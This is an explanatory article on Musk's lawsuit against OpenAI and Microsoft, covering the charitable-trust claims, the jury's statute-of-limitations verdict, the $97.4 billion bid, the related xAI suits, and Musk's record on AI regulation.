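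The complaint eventually included at least 19 counts, and in April 2025 the judge split them into two phases. The first dealt with Musk's donations and what he said OpenAI had promised in return. She left his antitrust claims for later. California's attorney general declined to join the lawsuit that month.

OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. A judge grants it only if the other side would have no case even with all the evidence read in its favour. In her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers let all four of Musk's first-phase claims against OpenAI go forward, along with one of his three against Microsoft. She decided only that Musk had enough evidence for a trial, which is much less than he would need to win one.

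The trial began on 27 April with jury selection, and Musk was the first witness. Gonzalez Rogers kept AI safety almost entirely out of the trial. When Musk's lawyer asked what Stuart Russell could discuss as an expert witness, she answered that existential risk was outside its scope. She also did not let the lawyers respond to some jurors' questions about AI safety, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). She said that a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

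### The claims that reached the jury

Two of the three claims before the jury depended on Musk having created a charitable trust. Such a trust exists when someone gives assets for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient has a legal duty to use them for it. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* lists the defendants for each claim.

| Claim | Against | What Musk had to show |
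|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation | He gave money for a specific charitable purpose, and they failed to keep to it |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three, and OpenAI's for-profit company | They received a benefit at his expense that they could not fairly keep |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust | Microsoft | It knew of the breach and gave substantial help |

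Two fraud claims had also survived the January order. They relied mainly on reassurances that Altman and Brockman gave Musk about the nonprofit in late 2017 and early 2018. Neither claim was on the verdict form, so the jurors were not asked to decide whether those reassurances were lies.

Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." He accepted that a nonprofit may own a business, as a museum may own a gift shop. But he argued that OpenAI was like a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). His evidence of personal gain included Brockman's stake of about $30 billion and Altman's holdings, worth more than $1.65 billion, in companies that had made deals with OpenAI.

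OpenAI's lawyers replied that the charity was richer than ever. The nonprofit's share of the business was worth roughly $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. That is a strong answer if Musk donated to make the charity wealthy, but a weaker one if he donated, as he said, to keep the technology open and out of investors' hands.

The claim against Microsoft depended on what its executives knew. In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard about Altman's plans for a commercial venture and wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors were aware of them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its leaders could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft could point to its contracts, in which OpenAI had stated that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya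 Nadella, testified that Musk had never complained to him about the investments.

Musk sought up to $134 billion in what he called "ill-gotten gains" and the removal of Altman and Brockman. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had attributed up to that amount of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. The amount is about 3,500 times the $38 million Musk gave.

Less than three weeks before the trial, Musk asked that any money go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him. OpenAI (2026) told the court that he was wrongly presenting this as a clarification. The change suited the main claim better, because someone enforcing a charitable trust normally recovers assets for the charity.

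### Why a donor could sue

Donors to a charity usually have no further say over their money. If the charity misuses it, the state's attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. Until 1964, nobody else in California could enforce a charitable trust. That year, the California Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in a trust, such as its trustees. The court thought it was impractical to leave all enforcement to the attorney general, but it also wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by members of the public.

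OpenAI argued that this did not help donors, citing the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that legal scholars write and judges often follow. The 1959 edition says that the person who creates a charitable trust cannot sue to enforce it, but the 2012 edition lets him sue. OpenAI said that California had never adopted the newer rule. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because the state's courts had been using the updated edition for years.

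She also relied on a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). If UCLA failed to meet the conditions, the money was to go to another medical school. UCLA accepted the gift but did not appoint anyone qualified, and a California court let the donor sue. The comparison helped Musk establish his right to sue, but the surgery donor had a contract that set conditions and named another recipient, and Musk has never produced anything like it.

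OpenAI also objected that the money no longer belonged to Musk by the time it reached OpenAI, because the intermediaries he had used, YC.org and the donor-advised funds, owned it from the moment he paid it in. His agreements with them described the contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable". Standing requires a plaintiff to have been injured personally, so OpenAI argued that Musk could not sue over what happened to money he no longer owned.

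Its best precedent was a 2022 appeal by Philip Pinkert, who had a donor-advised fund with Charles Schwab's charitable arm and thought its fees were too high. He lost because, although the appeals court accepted that he had a right to advise where his donations went, he had kept no such right over the money that paid the fees.

Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's position was different because he was suing the charity that ended up with the money, not the fund that had passed it on. He was also relying on a right he did have and had used, which was to recommend that the fund give to OpenAI. She added that if a gift through an intermediary could not support a lawsuit, donors would be unable to enforce a large share of charitable trusts.

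That reasoning matters to other donors because many large gifts now pass through these funds. But it comes from one trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it. If Musk appeals, OpenAI can also argue again that he lacked standing, as a separate reason to uphold its victory.

### Did the gifts come with conditions?

Musk still had to prove that he had created a trust. A gift to a charity creates one if it is for a particular purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes.

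OpenAI argued that Musk's donations were general gifts, and that his two supposed conditions, open source and nonprofit status, only described what it already was. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the second argument, because a gift can create a trust even when the donor's purpose matches the charity's own. A gift to a research hospital for medical research can do so, for example, although research is already a large part of the hospital's work. But the donor must have given the money for that purpose. The parties disputed whether Musk had, and she left that question for trial.

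At the trial, Musk's lawyers relied on text messages from 2015. Altman had asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". A few weeks later, Altman told Musk he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

The messages show that Musk cared about what OpenAI would become and that Altman knew it. But they read more like a negotiation than the terms of a gift, because they show a wish to discuss governance rather than an agreement on it. OpenAI's accounts recorded no restricted donations, and Musk's clearest written condition came too late to cover most of his money. A jury might still have believed him, because OpenAI's founding certificate contained similar promises. But he could easily have lost on this point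 if he had not already lost on the deadline.

### The deadline as a calendar

A statute of limitations sets how long a person has to sue. Musk had three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Under the discovery rule, the time starts when the claimant finds out about the wrong, or has good reason to, which may be later than when the wrong happened.

Musk filed his federal case on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates for his claims against OpenAI were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022, three and two years earlier. If he knew or should have known by the cut-off for a claim that OpenAI had broken its obligations to him, he had filed that claim too late. He added Microsoft to the case in November 2024, so the cut-off for that claim was November 2021 (MLex, *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI*, 2026).

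| Date | What happened | Distance from the three-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP; Musk did not reply | Almost 3 years before |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sent him a draft announcement of OpenAI LP; Musk did not reply | About 2 years 5 months before |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announced OpenAI LP; Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it | About 2 years 5 months before |
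| July 2019 | Microsoft publicly announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI LP | About 2 years before |
| September 2020 | Musk wrote in public that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" | More than 10 months before |
| **5 August 2021** | **Three-year cut-off** | |
| **5 August 2022** | **Two-year cut-off** | 1 year after |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion | About 17 months after |

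The comment from September 2020 was the hardest for Musk to explain. Responding to the news that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, he wrote that this seemed like "the opposite of open". Openness was one of the two conditions he says he had set. So almost four years before he filed the federal case, he had publicly accused OpenAI of something very close to what he later sued over.

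If his three years to sue began with that comment, they ended in September 2023, two months after he announced xAI. Even his first lawsuit would have been about five months late, so withdrawing the state case probably wasn't why he lost, although it did make the cut-off five months later.

His own testimony also weakened his case. He said in a deposition that he had started to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and OpenAI's lawyers treated this as when he discovered the alleged fraud. They also argued that he had stopped donating directly in 2017, and that OpenAI had spent his money years before the cut-off. If so, it is hard to see how OpenAI could have misused it in the later deals with Microsoft.

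### Musk's reply that the change was gradual

Musk answered that having suspicions did not amount to discovery, and that Altman and Brockman had calmed his suspicions by telling him they supported the nonprofit. He also said that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden the extent of the change. He knew in 2019 that it had a for-profit arm, but he claims he did not know that the arm was replacing the charity.

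Some of the evidence supports Musk. When OpenAI set up the for-profit, it transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the nonprofit. The cap on investors' profits was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would receive the remaining returns only after investors reached the cap. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the details of the cap. In March 2019, Altman told Musk that investors "should never expect a profit".

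The deals with Microsoft grew as well. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, with a right to up to $20 billion in profits. In 2021 it added $2 billion, with a right to up to $12 billion. In 2023 it added $10 billion, with a right to up to $60 billion, a limit that would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. Musk said this last deal made him realise what had happened. His lawyers argued that it removed the limits on profit, so the breach was either incomplete or not visible until then.

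This argument was serious enough that Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to dismiss the case over the deadline. But the jury also had to consider what Musk should have found out. He was a former co-chair who had received the term sheet and the announcement, and people close to him were hearing about OpenAI's plans. Shivon Zilis, who worked for him, sat on its board from 2020. If Musk believed that Microsoft had captured his charity, he had good reason to ask about the terms, and he could have sued if he got no answer.

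Musk's argument about the conditions on his donations made his argument about the deadline harder to defend. If he had given money only on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, then a for-profit subsidiary should have alarmed him in March 2019. If he would have accepted a subsidiary as long as it stayed subordinate to the nonprofit, like the gift shop in Molo's comparison, his delay makes more sense. But that condition was much vaguer, and it would have been harder to prove that Altman had agreed to it.

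### The verdict

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours. They answered only two of their eight questions, as shown in MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). They found unanimously that Musk had sued too late for both breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. As instructed, they then skipped the other six questions.

The claim against Microsoft also failed. According to Local News Matters, Microsoft could not be liable for helping with a breach of trust once Musk had lost the claim about the breach itself. Some reports attribute this failure to the deadline too, but the jury never reached that question.

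Gonzalez Rogers started hearing evidence on remedies before the jury returned its verdict, because she would decide the remedies herself. Wazzan had been testifying about the $134 billion for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to tell her the jury had reached a verdict.

The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have rejected its findings. She accepted them, dismissed the claims from the bench and promised a short written ruling. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, as quoted by Michigan Public (2026), adding that substantial evidence supported it.

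Musk said the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality". William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the decision "substantive". He said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts".

Musk is right that there was no ruling on the merits, and news reports that the jury had cleared OpenAI of breaching a trust were wrong. To decide whether he had sued in time, the jurors had to determine what he knew and when, and they did not accept his account. Savitt claimed far more than they had found. They did not decide whether Musk had attached conditions, whether Altman and Brockman had been honest with him, or whether anyone had enriched himself unfairly.

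They also did not decide two of OpenAI's other defences, laches and unclean hands. Laches is the rule that a claimant who waits unreasonably long can lose if the delay has harmed the other side. Under unclean hands, a court may refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI based its unclean hands defence on Musk's attempts to hire its employees for his own AI business. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* describes the defendants' broader complaint that Musk had himself done what he was criticising.

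### The appeal

Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He had only announced the appeal when The Decoder published *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), although the headline suggests he had already filed it. It is unclear whether he has filed it since.

Musk may have had to wait to appeal, because the second phase of the case was still open. A party can usually appeal only after the judge has resolved every claim, unless she enters a separate judgment on some of them.

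An appeal would also be difficult. Appeals judges review questions of law afresh, but they rarely overturn a trial court's factual findings, and the question of when Musk learned of the alleged breach is mostly factual.

The advisory jury gives Musk a small opening on appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, although using a jury helps make the outcome look legitimate. Federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to state her own findings of fact. The Ninth Circuit would therefore review her reasons more than the jury's, and Musk could challenge hers if they were too brief.

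If Musk won, he would probably get only another trial, where he would have to prove everything the jury skipped, including that his gifts had created a trust.

### The claims that remain

The second phase contains nine counts against OpenAI and Microsoft, including agreements to restrain trade, monopolisation, acquisitions that reduce competition, and false advertising. xAI is a plaintiff in this phase. The jury's finding about when Musk knew of the breach does not settle these claims, because the alleged victim is a competitor of OpenAI, not a donor.

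Musk's antitrust claims may still be hard to win. He would have to show that OpenAI and Microsoft had damaged competition, and witnesses had just spent three weeks describing how fierce the competition in AI was. In *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, Swift (2026) thought this testimony would not make the allegations easier to prove.

In July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims. In *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, Swift and Wilts (2026) doubted that the claims would get far, partly because Gonzalez Rogers had been sceptical of them.

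OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, two months after his $97.4 billion offer, and said he was using deliberate tactics to slow it down for his own benefit. Its counterclaims, for unfair competition and for interfering with its future business dealings, also belong to the second phase. Neither side's remaining claims appear to have been decided by December 2026.

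## Was the lawsuit a defence of OpenAI's mission or a competitor's move?

The lawsuit was probably both. People with no rival product made the same complaint about OpenAI as Musk, and the judge thought it serious enough for a trial. But most of what Musk asked for would have weakened one of xAI's main competitors, and in February 2025 he offered to buy the charity's assets himself.

### Who else made the complaint

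In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in the case through Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. They wrote that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about his part in making departing employees sign promises never to criticise the company. The group's objection is more persuasive than Musk's because any of the twelve who still held OpenAI equity would probably have gained from the restructuring they opposed, although former employees may have grievances and some go to work for competitors. Encode had also filed a brief against the restructuring.

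When Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for an injunction in March 2025, she called it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. She also thought the public interest and the possible harm from an unlawful conversion probably justified an early trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In the same order, she mentioned evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

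Musk's motives are easier to judge from what he was prepared to give up than from the merits of his complaint, because a sound complaint can still be made for selfish reasons. In April 2026, after asking that any damages go to OpenAI's charity, he promised not to seek an award "for himself, xAI, or any fund that he controls". He was responding to the judge's concern that he would use the trial to enrich himself, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). Mekelburg and Burnson's *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (2026) reported that he also dropped his two fraud claims. That fitted the promise, because damages for fraud normally go to the person who was deceived.

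When Musk gave up a claim to as much as $134 billion, OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush" and said he was trying to "recast his public narrative", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). The timing supports OpenAI's view, since Musk made the change 20 months after filing the federal case. Giving up the claim was a real concession, even if he was unlikely to win the money. But xAI would have benefited from that much money leaving OpenAI's business, whoever received it, and Musk still wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman.

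### What xAI stood to gain

A delay alone could have hurt OpenAI. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) said that if it failed to simplify its structure, some recent investors could withhold money they had promised and others could take their investment back with interest. The injunction Musk wanted would have blocked the restructuring those investors were waiting for.

His first lawsuit could have helped xAI more directly. He argued that OpenAI had promised to open-source its latest technology and not to license it to Microsoft. If a court had enforced that promise, every competitor, including xAI, could have used OpenAI's best models for free.

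At the trial on 30 April 2026, OpenAI's side asked Musk whether xAI had trained Grok by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He called it a general practice among AI companies. Asked whether that meant yes, he said, "Partly", and added that companies routinely used other companies' models to check their own.

OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models, so the admission was awkward for Musk, who was accusing OpenAI of breaking its promises. It shows how closely the two companies compete, but it is weak evidence about why he sued. He could have believed that OpenAI had betrayed its mission and still let his engineers copy its models' outputs.

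Musk's plans in 2017 are more relevant. He was willing to put OpenAI's work into a for-profit company as long as he controlled it at first, so it is hard to believe that he objected to profit itself. He could more plausibly have objected to other people profiting from a charity he had funded, and a donor might have that grievance without owning a competitor.

While the jury was out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony", Law360 reported, because Musk was warning about the risks of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit company "in the exact space". The remark was not a ruling on his motives.

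Her decision to keep existential risk out of the trial also left Musk's motive partly untested. Musk's lawyers had written in his complaint that OpenAI's approach to safety had gone from "shambolic" to "affirmatively harmful". OpenAI had replied by citing an October 2024 study that gave xAI 0 out of 5 for managing risk. The jurors heard little about either accusation, so Musk had almost no chance to argue that he sued mainly out of fear of AI, and OpenAI could barely use xAI's record to dispute it.

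### The $97.4 billion offer

On 10 February 2025, six days after the injunction hearing, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer from Musk and a group of private investors to buy the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business, for $97.375 billion. Musk had asked the court to stop those same assets from benefiting private investors.

*Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion ‘all cash’ OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025) describes the four-page letter, in which the buyers expected to pay entirely in cash and did not make the deal depend on borrowing. They wanted access to OpenAI's records, equipment and key staff before agreeing a final price. The offer would lapse on 10 May.

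The named buyers were xAI and six investment firms: Baron Capital, Valor, Atreides, Vy, 8VC and a fund belonging to Hollywood executive Ari Emanuel. Several of the firms had large stakes in Musk's other companies. The Wall Street Journal, cited by ThePrint, reported that xAI might merge with OpenAI after a purchase. Investors had recently valued xAI at $40 billion, less than half the value of the offer Musk was leading.

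Altman publicly refused the same day, and the board voted unanimously against the offer on 14 February. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, called the offer Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition", Fortune (2025) reported. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, wrote that the proposal was not in the best interests of the nonprofit's mission (quoted in Arab News' *OpenAI board unanimously rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion proposal* (2025)). Another OpenAI lawyer, Andrew Nussbaum, said a competitor could not decide what those interests were, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*.

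The offer could cause trouble even though OpenAI refused it. At the time, OpenAI was considering a plan for the nonprofit to exchange its interest in the business for shares in a new company, which might have cost the nonprofit its control of the business. A charity may not hand valuable assets to private investors for less than they are worth, and state attorneys general can step in if it does.

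Suppose OpenAI's advisers had valued the nonprofit's interest, including control, at $50 billion. Without another buyer, the attorneys general would have had only that estimate and their own. After a public offer of $97.4 billion, the directors would have had to explain why the charity should accept about half as much. Any increase in the charity's share would have reduced the shares of OpenAI's investors and employees. Musk's lawyer added to the pressure by saying that Musk's group would match or beat a higher offer.

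Jonathan Macey, a professor at Yale Law School, told Reuters that the bid was "definitely throwing a wrench in things". He was concerned with what would happen if the nonprofit preferred to sell to someone else for less. The directors could answer that a charity has to pursue its mission and need not take the highest price. That answer is convincing if the nonprofit keeps control, but much less so if it is about to give up control to its own investors for less.

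OpenAI calls the bid a "sham". It says the letter contained no proof of financing, and that the buyers based their price partly on projections OpenAI had never given them. One buyer, Ron Baron, said on CNBC that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. According to OpenAI, he also suggested the bid's purpose was to get "behind the wall" at the company. OpenAI traces the price to a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a novel by Iain Banks, one of Musk's favourite writers.

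Some of this is weaker than it sounds. Buyers often make an opening offer before reviewing a company's accounts in detail, and the letter left the final price open to negotiation. Musk also put a joke into his 2022 offer for Twitter, $54.20 a share, and he ended up paying that price.

Baron's comment is harder to dismiss, as is the statement by Musk's lawyers, within days of the offer, that he would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. They were treating the bid as a way to stop the restructuring or make it more expensive, which is probably what it mainly was. The bid could have helped the charity by raising the price and xAI by slowing the restructuring, so Musk did not have to choose between the two aims.

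### What the nonprofit received instead

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a different restructuring. The nonprofit received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft received about 27%. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion at the time, so the nonprofit's stake was worth $130 billion. That is $32.6 billion more than Musk's group had offered, or about a third more.

The comparison depends heavily on the date, because OpenAI's value had more than tripled in a year:

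| Date of valuation | OpenAI's value | Value of a 26% stake | Compared with the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $40.8 billion | $56.6 billion less |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | $78.0 billion | $19.4 billion less |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $130.0 billion | $32.6 billion more |

A 26% stake in OpenAI is worth more than Musk's bid only if the company is worth at least $375 billion, which it was not in February 2025, so his offer was generous at the time. The nonprofit did better by refusing because OpenAI kept growing. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers valued the nonprofit's stake at roughly $200 billion, about twice the bid.

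Musk's group would have paid the nonprofit in cash, which cannot fall in value as shares can, but would have taken control of the business. Under the October deal, the nonprofit kept control.

No public document shows that the $97.4 billion bid raised the nonprofit's share. It may have, because everyone involved knew about the bid, and giving the nonprofit shares worth much less would have looked bad. OpenAI complained that Musk was artificially raising the minimum value of the nonprofit's interest. But the nonprofit might have received 26% without the bid.

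### OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI brought two counterclaims against Musk and xAI, both based on the bid. It alleged that the bid was deceptive and that Musk had made it to hinder a competitor, in violation of California's unfair competition law. It also accused him of tortious interference, meaning that he had deliberately and wrongfully damaged its business relationships with investors, employees and customers. It asked for money, including punitive damages, and an order to stop him from doing it again.

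The complaint about price is odd because the nonprofit was one of the parties bringing these claims. A charity was objecting that somebody had valued its property too highly. OpenAI can reply that a fake offer gives a false price, and that the nonprofit also suffers if the business it owns cannot raise money. Still, the other shareholders had the most to lose from a higher valuation.

OpenAI cited other actions by Musk as evidence of a pattern of harassment. He had discouraged investors from joining Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and had shared a letter, widely considered a hoax, that accused Altman and Brockman of deceit. OpenAI also cited his support for the 2023 pause letter, but this is weak evidence of harassment because the Future of Life Institute wrote that letter.

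The allegation about OpenAI's internal documents is more serious. In spring 2023, Musk's personal lawyer demanded to see them, presenting Musk as a worried former donor and director. When OpenAI tried to restrict their use, the lawyer said the company would "regret this conversation". OpenAI says Musk never disclosed that he was building a competitor "in secret".

OpenAI says Musk got access to the confidential documents about two weeks before he criticised the company on CNBC in mid-May. His plans for X.AI had been public since mid-April, so OpenAI could have known about the new company before it handed them over. His lawyer still should have mentioned it, since a former director who owns a competitor has a very different reason to want confidential documents.

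Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the counterclaims, arguing that OpenAI was attacking protected speech, including his warnings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Law360, *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*). California also protects what people say in the course of a lawsuit, but in August 2025 the judge let the counterclaims continue because promoting the bid in the media was too far removed from arguing a case in court (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). In the same ruling she threw out Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had engaged in racketeering (Swift, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, 2025).

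The judge had not decided whether the bid was a sham. The jury did not settle Musk's motives either, because it never reached OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which concerned his recruiting.

### xAI's other lawsuits

xAI has also sued OpenAI twice without relying on Musk's donations. In September 2025 it accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets through engineers who had left xAI. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted by Reuters (2026). xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal or that the engineers used stolen material in their new jobs.

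xAI's revised complaint focused on one former engineer, Xuechen Li, and added an allegation that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to talk about his earlier work. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June and said it would be "futile" to continue, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She found that xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which the law does not count as theft.

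xAI appealed on 13 July. Hours later OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs, because the case "should never have been filed". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, pointed out that Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets only four days earlier. xAI was therefore not the only company to make this kind of accusation, though that does nothing to repair its own case.

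The other lawsuit has gone better for xAI. In August 2025 xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over the deal that put ChatGPT into the iPhone. They accuse the two companies of conspiring to restrict competition and are seeking billions of dollars. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reported that Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case that November and did not explain why.

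Apple settled on 14 September 2026, but the case against OpenAI continued, according to Katz's *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (2026). OpenAI asked unsuccessfully to see the settlement terms, which it thought might undermine the remaining allegations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

Both of xAI's lawsuits are ordinary business disputes that don't depend on OpenAI's charitable mission. They show that Musk's company sues OpenAI for commercial reasons, which makes a commercial motive for his own lawsuit more likely. But xAI filed them more than a year after Musk first sued as a donor, so they are only indirect evidence of what he wanted in 2024.

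### What the lawsuit changed

On 5 May 2025, while the case was under way, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control of the business and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. No court ordered OpenAI to change its structure, but two months earlier Gonzalez Rogers had offered Musk an early trial, which gave OpenAI a reason to worry about the original plan.

Taylor gave a different explanation, saying the board had decided after talking to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based. His explanation is believable, though OpenAI had an obvious reason not to credit Musk while he was suing it. The attorneys general could challenge the restructuring without having to prove that anyone had made them a promise. Delaware's attorney general had told the court in a brief that she was already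 reviewing the restructuring, and California's had declined to join Musk's lawsuit.

The attorneys general used that power to set conditions before the October restructuring. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can block a model's release, and its chair cannot sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to how it is governed.

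These terms came from the two states. Musk had lost his request for an injunction by then, and his trial was still six months away. He may have strengthened the states' position by keeping the subject in the news, putting a price on the nonprofit's assets and making a quick restructuring riskier. The former employees and the nonprofits that opposed the plan added to the pressure. The attorneys general would almost certainly have reviewed the restructuring without Musk, though they might have settled for less.

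Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said on the day of the May announcement that the lawsuit would continue. If Musk had wanted only to keep the nonprofit in charge, he could have claimed a partial victory and stopped. But OpenAI still planned to remove the cap on investors' returns, and it had not gone back to sharing its best models. Those reasons might have led a sincere critic to continue, as a competitor would have done anyway.

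The change that most clearly came from Musk was the release of internal documents. His lawsuit put the founders' emails, Brockman's notes and the terms of the Microsoft deals on the public record, whereas the attorneys general negotiated largely in private. Several witnesses, including former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness that predated his brief removal by the board in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) said that Altman had "hardly emerged unscathed" from a case he won. The documents also revealed Musk's demand for control in 2017, which OpenAI has used against him ever since.

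## Is Musk's concern about AI sincere, and what else could explain the record?

Musk is probably sincere about the danger of AI, but his fear explains only part of what he has done. He has supported some rules that would have bound his own company and fought others in court. xAI also does less about safety than some companies whose leaders are less worried about AI. His record on regulation is better evidence of his sincerity than his speeches, because supporting a binding rule can put his own company at a disadvantage.

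### Calls for a regulator

In July 2017, while he was co-chair of OpenAI, Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He asked for a new agency that would first find out what developers were doing and then write safety rules. He argued that governments usually regulate an industry only after it has hurt people, and that with AI this would be too late. The agency would have looked into OpenAI and Tesla as well as Google.

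Musk repeated his call for an AI regulator after he had an AI company of his own to protect. In September 2023, two months after announcing xAI, he told senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", according to the Future of Life Institute. He compared the regulator he wanted to a referee.

Supporting a specific bill commits a person to more than calling for regulation in general, which leaves them free to object to every actual bill. On 26 August 2024, days before the final vote on California's SB 1047, Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

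Musk's support for California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 is the best single piece of evidence that his concern is sincere. xAI was then building a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in Memphis, so the bill would very likely have covered its next models, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. However, his support amounted to little more than a post, and the governor vetoed the bill, so xAI never had to comply.

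### His time in government

From January to May 2025, Musk worked for President Trump and in practice led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary body that cut federal spending and staff. The US AI Safety Institute, a small group within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was already close to the fact-finding agency he had described in 2017. It studied and tested new models with their developers' consent.

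Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, and the director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute left in early February. Later that month, news reports said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, mostly recent hires. The plan threatened much of the institute's staff because the institute was barely a year old. In March NIST dismissed 73 people, far fewer than expected, and it is unclear how many of them worked on AI safety. In June, after Musk had left the government, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

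There is no good evidence that Musk singled out the institute. The cuts affected new employees across the government, whatever their jobs. But he had more influence over federal staffing than almost anyone, and he does not appear to have used it to protect the people doing the work he had asked for. If he really thought AI was the biggest threat to civilisation, protecting them would have been an easy way to act on that belief.

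### Rules xAI accepted and rules it fought

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code to help AI developers comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers severe risks from the most advanced models, so it must show in some other way that it meets the law's transparency and copyright requirements. xAI said it supported AI safety but that other requirements were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's* (2025).

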